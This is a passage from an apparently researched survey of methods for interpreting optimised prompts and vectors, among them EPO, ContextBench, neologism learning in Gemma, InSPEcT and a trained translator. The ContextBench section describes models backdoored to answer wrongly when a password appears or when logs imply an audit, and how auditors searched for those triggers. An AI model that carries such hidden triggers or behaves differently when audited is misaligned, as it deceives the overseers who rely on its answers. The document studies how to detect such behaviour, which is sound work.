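2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how every possible replacement of a single token would change the objective. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ should change it by about $g_i \cdot (E_b - E_a)$.
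3. Shortlist the best replacements at each position, and create new prompts by making one of these replacements at random.
4. Run the model on all the new prompts and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat from step 2. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one and continue from there, which helps the search to leave poor solutions.

The output is a range of prompts, from fluent ones with modest activation to strange ones with high activation. The estimate in step 2 assumes that the objective changes linearly between two embeddings, which may be far apart. Cardoso and colleagues tested this estimate for greedy coordinate gradient, the method that EPO extends. Among the shortlisted replacements that raised the activation, high-ranked tokens were barely more common than low-ranked ones, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. Because the gradient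 only weakly predicts which replacements will help, these methods depend on testing many candidates. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, EPO tests 256 candidates per round for 300 rounds.

Their main example is a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open model:

| Part of the optimised prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.3 | 32 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.7 | 45 |
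| "Exsample" | 5.0 | 49 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.4 | about 3,000 |
| "Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.2 | about 3,500 |

Ordinary passages of the same length typically have a perplexity of about 40. A person can easily see what even the strangest of these prompts has in common with the others. The neuron also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". Some prompts combine several expressions for "example", which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from separate detectors. Ordinary text would rarely show this because people seldom write "ie example".

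Below an activation of 5, the neuron responds to many things that have nothing to do with examples. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so an unlucky run would have missed the pattern. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that activated it more than any dataset passage did, but they pointed to words such as "modules", to numbered lists and to the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what this neuron does, and finding the strongest input doesn't help much if a neuron has no single meaning.

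### Sparse-autoencoder features and ContextBench

Features from sparse autoencoders should be better targets than neurons, since training encourages each one to have a single meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for methods that rewrite text to change a model's internal activations or behaviour. In 205 of them, the method must activate a given feature of a Gemma or Llama model. In another 500, it must write a new sentence in a short story that makes a different final word likely. The remaining ten involve models with hidden triggers.

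They also developed two variants of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o for new prompts based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and a random selection of others, and has a second model fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when any single change would make the prompt worse. The table gives the share of features for which each method reached a higher activation than the best dataset passages and than standard EPO.

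| Method | Beat dataset passages | Beat standard EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, given a description and dataset passages | 17.3% | 2.7% |

Only prompts with a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100 counted. The upper limit is high enough that a prompt can count as fluent without being a sentence. In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, a prompt containing "canine not running" followed by stray brackets and quotation marks had a perplexity of about 6,700, although the two studies used different models to measure perplexity.

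In the story tasks, even fluent changes can succeed for the wrong reason. One story was about a politician's healthcare plan, and the goal was to make the model likely to predict "rash" as a description of the plan. EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which led the model to predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

Cardoso and colleagues found that standard EPO beat greedy coordinate gradient on only 36.8% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B. This seems to contradict ContextBench, but they ignored fluency when comparing activations, and they gave greedy coordinate gradient six independent attempts per feature. EPO spent the same effort on one population, which tends to fill up with variations of a single prompt. Their method, ADAPT, starts from text to which the model assigns high probability and keeps several groups of prompts separate. It beat greedy coordinate gradient on 70.4% of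 the features and EPO on 78.6%.

To test whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset passages). Adding a fluency penalty to greedy coordinate gradient made no significant difference to the scores. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.645, and ADAPT's prompts scored highest.

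However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset passages before scoring, so the scores don't show whether someone could identify an unknown feature from the prompts alone.

### What optimisation adds to dataset passages

The usual way to interpret a feature is to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages that activate the feature most. These passages are readable because they come from real text, and one pass through the data covers thousands of features. An EPO run takes about 200 seconds per feature and an ADAPT run about 80, so optimisation is faster only for a few features, or for targets such as a combination of features that nobody has catalogued.

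Optimisation helps most when the dataset is misleading. If the dataset discusses a topic only in French, its passages can't show whether a feature detects the topic or the language. A search can test combinations of properties that the dataset lacks. Graham and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages mostly mention recent celebrities, but EPO-based methods activated it more strongly with mentions of famous people from the past. The published description of another feature misled GPT-4o, but the optimised prompts showed that the feature mostly responds to the number 1. Cardoso and colleagues maximised two features together, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and the search produced "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

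Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of text, using random directions in Pythia's activation space as targets. EPO found higher activations when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they restricted EPO to prompts of roughly normal perplexity. Much of EPO's lead therefore came from text that people wouldn't write, and an extreme prompt may not represent what a unit usually does. Dataset passages with moderate activation are a better guide to its usual behaviour, and optimised prompts can then test whether an explanation based on those passages holds for unusual inputs.

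Dataset passages help least with finding a hidden trigger, because the trigger may not occur in any available text. ContextBench includes models that Graham and colleagues trained to answer science questions wrongly when a password appears. They used EPO to search for prompts that made the wrong answers more likely, then checked whether those prompts contained the password. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found a password of two or three tokens. The model's behaviour changes only when the whole password is present, so a search that replaces one token at a time gets no signal that it is getting closer.

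For another model, the trigger was any system log implying that someone was auditing the model. EPO again failed when it targeted the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a direction in activation space that indicates whether the trigger is present, and had EPO maximise activation along that direction instead. The new prompts were much closer to real triggers and produced the wrong answers nearly every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

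## Asking the model to describe the vector

A vector may have a meaning that no single word expresses. The Dutch word "gezelligheid" has no exact English equivalent, but a Dutch speaker can explain it as something like warmth and cosiness in company. If a language model could explain an optimised vector in the same way, a person could read the explanation instead of interpreting the vector from its nearest tokens.

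Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some of a model's concepts have no human word. They propose coining new words for these concepts. They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can cover any concept. They accept that such a description may always exist, but expect it to be cumbersome. Without the word "house", English speakers would have to define a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". On either view, it may be possible to describe a vector that has no word of its own.

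### Adding a word to a frozen model

In October 2025, Hewitt and colleagues tested neologism learning, which adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model from Google with four billion weights. Each training example contained an ordinary question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new token in the blank, and an answer with a chosen property. A stronger model wrote the answers, following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". The training examples left out these instructions, so the embedding could only learn the property from the answers.

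The loss compares each answer $y_c$ that has the property with an answer $y_r$ that Gemma would normally give. Let $x$ be the question with its request, $\theta_0$ the model before training, and

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} ,$$

which is positive if training has made the answer more probable. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) ,$$

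where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term favours the wanted answer over the normal one, and the second makes the wanted answer more probable than it was before. (The published formula adds the original model's term where the standard method subtracts it, presumably a misprint.) Simply maximising the probability of the wanted answers worked less well, especially for flattery and for frequent use of the word "like".

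For each of seven properties, the researchers trained on 2,100 answers to 700 questions and tested on 100 other questions. They measured the property by counting words or sentences, or by having Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro score it from 1 to 10. If $b$ is Gemma's normal score, $t$ the score of the training answers and $s$ the score under test, the share of the gap closed is

$$100 \times \frac{s - b}{t - b} .$$

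For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. With the trained vector, Gemma averaged 1.9, which closed 98% of the gap.

They then asked Gemma what the new word meant. For plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's synonym, or with a longer description based on its answers, and measured the property again.

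| Property | Trained vector | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
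| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The average for the first synonym depends heavily on the single-sentence vector, for which Gemma's first suggestion was "statement". Without that vector, the average falls from 25% to 15%.

The vectors also behaved somewhat like ordinary words. On five of the properties, vectors trained with a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern and 75% in other phrasings. Training with sixteen patterns, including negated ones such as "Give me a not ___ answer", raised the 75% to 96%. Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, for answers that were short, contained numbers, or were more probable according to a Gemini model. When a prompt asked for all three properties at once, using the new words gave a combined score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for putting five worked examples in the prompt.

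The researchers also trained vectors for five subtler concepts, such as references to islands, and most of these worked about as well as prompts that stated the concept. But they tested Gemma's descriptions only for the seven simpler properties.

### Synonyms that people would not recognise

The researchers first tested the single-sentence vector informally by asking Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word, without putting the word in its usual request. Gemma's reply gave an invented etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "lack" and "absence". When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request for "a lack answer" cut the median answer of a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from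 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects a model much as the vector does, though people see no connection between the two. They checked that "lack" shares no word fragments with a real synonym such as "laconic". Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so putting an odd noun in the request isn't enough to shorten the answer.

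The evidence that "lack" has this meaning only for machines is weaker. Both models come from Google and may have learnt the association from similar training. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves something out. One could ask people what they expect from such an answer, and test the word on models from other companies.

When the researchers asked for synonyms together with the usual request, Gemma gave more sensible ones for the single-sentence vector, including "statement" and "declaration". Many of the other synonyms seem to describe the vector's starting point. For example, the vector for frequent "like" started at the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for that vector were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The best of these, "single", closed 5% of the gap.

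The short-answer vector started at "accurate", and the synonyms the model gave for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word "accurate" alone closes 27% of the gap, and the first synonym, "exact", closes only nine percentage points more. Like a nearest-token reading, these synonyms may therefore reflect the vector's starting point rather than the effect of training. Asking for synonyms of each vector before training would show which ones training added.

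### Describing a behaviour while showing it

For the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word. The questions covered synonyms, the kind of response the word describes, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. Gemma also answered almost the same questions without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash read both sets of answers and wrote a single instruction.

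It is hard to tell how much Gemma described the behaviour, because its answers also displayed it. The vector for frequent use of "like" made Gemma write sentences such as "I'm, like, responding this way". In its explicit descriptions, Gemma mentioned short, isolated thoughts but never the word "like", yet Gemini's instruction was to use the word often. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have picked this up from how Gemma wrote.

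The flattery vector raises the same doubt. When the researchers asked what such responses were like, Gemma called them robotic and overly formal in one answer and a playful way to avoid a direct reply in another. Gemma did mention warmth and admiration when asked about tone, but nearly every answer also praised the person asking. Gemini's instruction to begin with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence closed 100% of the gap, but any attentive reader of the transcript could have written the same instruction.

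The single-sentence vector is better evidence that Gemma can describe a vector, because Gemma wrote outright that such responses are exactly one complete sentence. For the wrong-answer vector, Gemma wrote in one reply that the responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A simple control would be to give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma produced with the vector, without any descriptions, and ask it to write the instruction from those. If that instruction closed as much of the gap, Gemma's own descriptions would have added nothing to what Gemini could learn from Gemma's behaviour. A description based on behaviour could still be useful to someone who wants to know what a vector does.

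### Copying internal states into another prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had earlier found a way to get descriptions without asking a question about the vectors. Their method, InSPEcT, takes the states that a soft prompt produces inside the model and copies them into a second prompt:

1. Run the model on a soft prompt of $n$ vectors and record the state $p_i^{\ell}$ at each position $i$ after layer $\ell$.
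2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other classification tasks with their labels, followed by $n$ placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, and at layer $\ell^*$ replace each placeholder's state $x_i^{\ell^*}$ with $p_i^{\ell}$.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it treats the copied states as a task description, it should follow the pattern and write one out.

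All the vectors contribute to the description together, so no single vector needs a meaning of its own.

Ramati and colleagues tested InSPEcT on the five tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used, with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The soft prompts were 7 to 56 vectors long. The best descriptions named every class label and closely matched descriptions written by people. One for film reviews read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They left TREC out of their main results because the soft prompts for that task were neither accurate nor readable.

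Descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. This suggests the model wasn't just guessing a common task, such as sentiment, because the second prompt lists classification tasks. Lucky guesses should have been about as common early in training as later. Longer soft prompts were also easier to describe, perhaps because each vector has to hold less information.

InSPEcT could also detect shortcuts that a soft prompt had learnt. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur more often with one label than the others, so a model can score well by relying on them. The researchers changed the second prompt to ask which features the model used for each label, then counted these words in the output. Their frequency rose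 from the start of training, while that of two comparison groups of words fell slightly.

They then checked whether the model relied on the shortcuts. For example, if 65% of the examples containing "outside" really have the label associated with that word, and the model gives that label to 70% of them, its bias is five percentage points. The bias was positive on average for telltale words that appeared in the description and around zero for those that didn't.

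This is useful evidence because the researchers learned something about the soft prompts from the descriptions that they would not have learned from the name of the task. But it is still a correlation, and training might have made the model mention more of SNLI's vocabulary in general while separately increasing its bias. A better comparison group would contain words that are common in SNLI but unrelated to any label.

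InSPEcT also depends heavily on the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that most gave nonsense. They chose the best combination by comparing the output with the correct answers, which someone examining an unknown soft prompt wouldn't have. Even then, the output for TREC included "The final answer is" followed by the number 6. On a new collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels with the chosen layers.

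### Training a translator

In May 2026, Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of Llama, the translator, to put soft prompts into words. It needs no search over layers. Each training example paired a soft prompt with a description of its task.

A first version was trained on 5,500 artificial classification tasks, each with five related labels, to list each task's labels. On tasks it had not seen, it named 80% of the labels. For a task with the labels drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it listed all five and added harp, cello and banjo. For another task, it listed only the five correct labels, which were pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. It would be very unlikely to guess these five words without information from the vectors.

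The soft prompt that yielded that last list classified only 41% of its test examples correctly. Kongsomjit and colleagues argue that this contradicts the link Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and readability, and suggest that a soft prompt may encode the right task even when the model can't carry it out. Labels may also be easier to learn than the rule for choosing between them. A soft prompt can get the model to answer with one of five words long before it gets the model to choose the right one, and the translator only had to name the words.

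A second version of the translator learnt to write full instructions by training on 539 varied language tasks. The researchers tested it by plug-in evaluation on 96 other tasks, scoring how much the model's output overlapped with the correct output. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, while InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. The translator's score is slightly inflated, because the researchers sampled ten descriptions for each task and kept the one that did best on the training examples. An earlier test without this selection gave 0.18.

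But 32% may be close to the best a description could achieve in this test. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only 0.236, about a third of the soft prompts' average. An instruction may leave out the exact wording and format that the dataset expects, while a soft prompt can learn them from 450 examples. The gap between the translator and the soft prompt is therefore a poor measure of how well the translator identified the task.

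The descriptions worked at least as well on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as on Llama, so they didn't just happen to suit one model. When the translator failed, however, its output still read like a proper instruction, which makes its failures harder to spot than InSPEcT's nonsense. For example, it described a soft prompt that rated films on a five-point scale as sorting messages into invitations, requests to repost and other information.

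The translator also learnt to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because no description in its training data explained how. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a discriminatory hiring prompt, which a translator of this kind would probably describe only as a prompt for ranking job applicants. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest training future translators on tasks built from known smaller steps, so that the correct description includes those steps. Training a translator to expose hidden biases would presumably also require soft prompts with known biases.

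### Describing images with and without the vectors

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, from September 2026, includes a control that was missing from the Gemma experiment. Its object-detection prompts were trained vectors placed between the image and the written request. When the researchers asked the vision-language model directly what the vectors meant, it usually identified them as the space character they had been initialised from. When they asked in the setting where the vectors had been trained, the model began listing the objects' positions instead of describing the vectors.

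The researchers therefore had the model first describe the objects in each training image with the vectors in place, and then condense these descriptions into one written instruction. They tested the instruction without the vectors, and repeated the procedure with descriptions written without the vectors. The scores below measure how accurately the model found the objects, from 0 to 100, averaged over 20 datasets.

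| Input to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction from descriptions written without the vectors | 12.2 |
| Instruction from descriptions written with the vectors | 12.5 |
| The vectors themselves | 14.7 |

Most of the instruction's benefit came from having the model look at the images and describe them. The vectors added 0.3 points on average, with gains on ten datasets and losses on the other ten. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* treats differences below about one point on a single dataset as ties, because retraining with another random seed changes the scores by about that much. The vectors added more on aerial images (4.1 points) and documents (2.6), but the overall result gives little reason to think that the instruction explains the vectors.

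The instruction was also a poor substitute on a newer version of the model. It scored 9.3, slightly below the 9.9 that the model achieved with the objects' names alone. The original vectors, copied over without retraining, scored 11.6 in this comparison and 10.7 in another table in the paper. Both scores are higher than the instruction's, so the vectors retained useful information that the description had lost.

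The same researchers had more success with soft prompts for arithmetic. When they gave a small model only the vectors and asked it to explain them, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When they put the numbers 53 and 93 after the vectors, as in training, and asked for the task prompt, it answered "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" But with numbers present, the model may have started doing the task and then described what it was doing, much as Gemma's answers showed the behaviour they were supposed to describe.

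The model could do a task well with a soft prompt and still describe the task badly. With the soft prompt for adding one-digit numbers, it gave the right answer 96% of the time, but when the researchers asked it for the task prompt, it usually described the task as continuing a sequence.

### What makes a vector describable

Training a vector inside a sentence seems to help the model answer questions about it. "Give me a ___ answer" gives the vector the role of an adjective, which lets the model use English grammar to talk about it. In the earlier experiment with "Be concise", Gemma described vectors trained inside a command much better than vectors trained before the message. But a sentence isn't necessary, since InSPEcT and the translator both described soft prompts that had never been part of one. It also isn't always enough, since the vector for frequent "like" had the same role as the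 others, but Gemma's synonyms for it were words for being alone.

That vector also shows that a simple behaviour can be hard to describe. English has no common adjective for an answer that uses one word often, whereas single-sentence answers and film-review sentiment have familiar names. How easily people already talk about a behaviour may therefore matter more than how simple it is. This would also fit the result for the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt, where written instructions to check the work recovered only about 2% of the effect, although that test used a much stricter measure.

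Nobody has yet isolated the effect of model size. The best descriptions of single vectors came from a model with four billion parameters, and the vision-language model with eight billion could not explain its vectors, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way. All these models are small by the standards of 2026. Larger models may be better at describing their inputs, but they may also use vectors in more complicated ways.

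The effect of a vector's starting point on the model's description deserves more attention. Gemma's synonyms often resembled the word a vector had started from, and the vision-language model reported the space character. A further experiment could train vectors for the same behaviour from ten unrelated words, in models of several sizes from one family, and ask each model to describe its vectors. Features shared by the ten descriptions would be more likely to come from training than from the starting word.

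### What plug-in evaluation can show

A description that passes plug-in evaluation changes the measured behaviour in the way the vector does, but it may still describe the vector wrongly. In the Gemma experiment, the wrong-answer vector was trained on answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gemini's description instead told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It closed 127% of the gap because the judge scored only how wrong the answers were, and gibberish counts as very wrong. A person who read the description would expect nonsense from the vector and might not watch for believable false answers.

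A correct description can also fail when used in a prompt. Gemma accurately gave "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" as synonyms for the long-answer vector. But asking for "a detailed answer" made Gemma's answers about 45 words shorter than usual, and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. The failure lies in how Gemma responds to these words, since a person would still have learnt from them what the vector does.

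A high score reflects only the property the researchers chose to measure. For example, a description of the discriminatory hiring prompt could reproduce the prompt's average performance exactly but omit the discrimination. The test would reveal this only if an auditor already suspected which group was at risk.

A more direct test of the description would be for people to read it, predict how the model will respond to new inputs with the vector in place, and compare their predictions with the actual responses. "Lack" would fail this test if people couldn't tell what it meant, "lengthy" would pass, and the test would reveal the error in the description of wrong answers. Ramati and colleagues also suggest editing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and checking whether the model's performance changes accordingly.

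Another idea, proposed in 2026, avoids asking the model for a description at all. It approximates the effect of a soft prompt by a weighted mix of ordinary prompts $h_1, \dots, h_K$:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_\theta(y \mid h_k) - \log Z ,$$

where $y$ is the next token and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights can be negative. A soft prompt for formal writing might come out as 1.5 times "Write formally" minus 0.5 times "Write casually". One would choose the weights to minimise the KL divergence from the soft prompt's own distribution, so the fit would have to match every token's probability and not just a single score.

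No results seem to have been published for this proposal. The list must include ordinary prompts whose effects combine to match the soft prompt's, and these are hard to choose when nobody understands the soft prompt. If two prompts on the list have nearly the same effect, weights of 5 and −4 may fit almost as well as 1 and 0, and the reader would learn little from either pair. Fixed weights may also be too simple, since the mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues studied contributed different information at different points in an answer.
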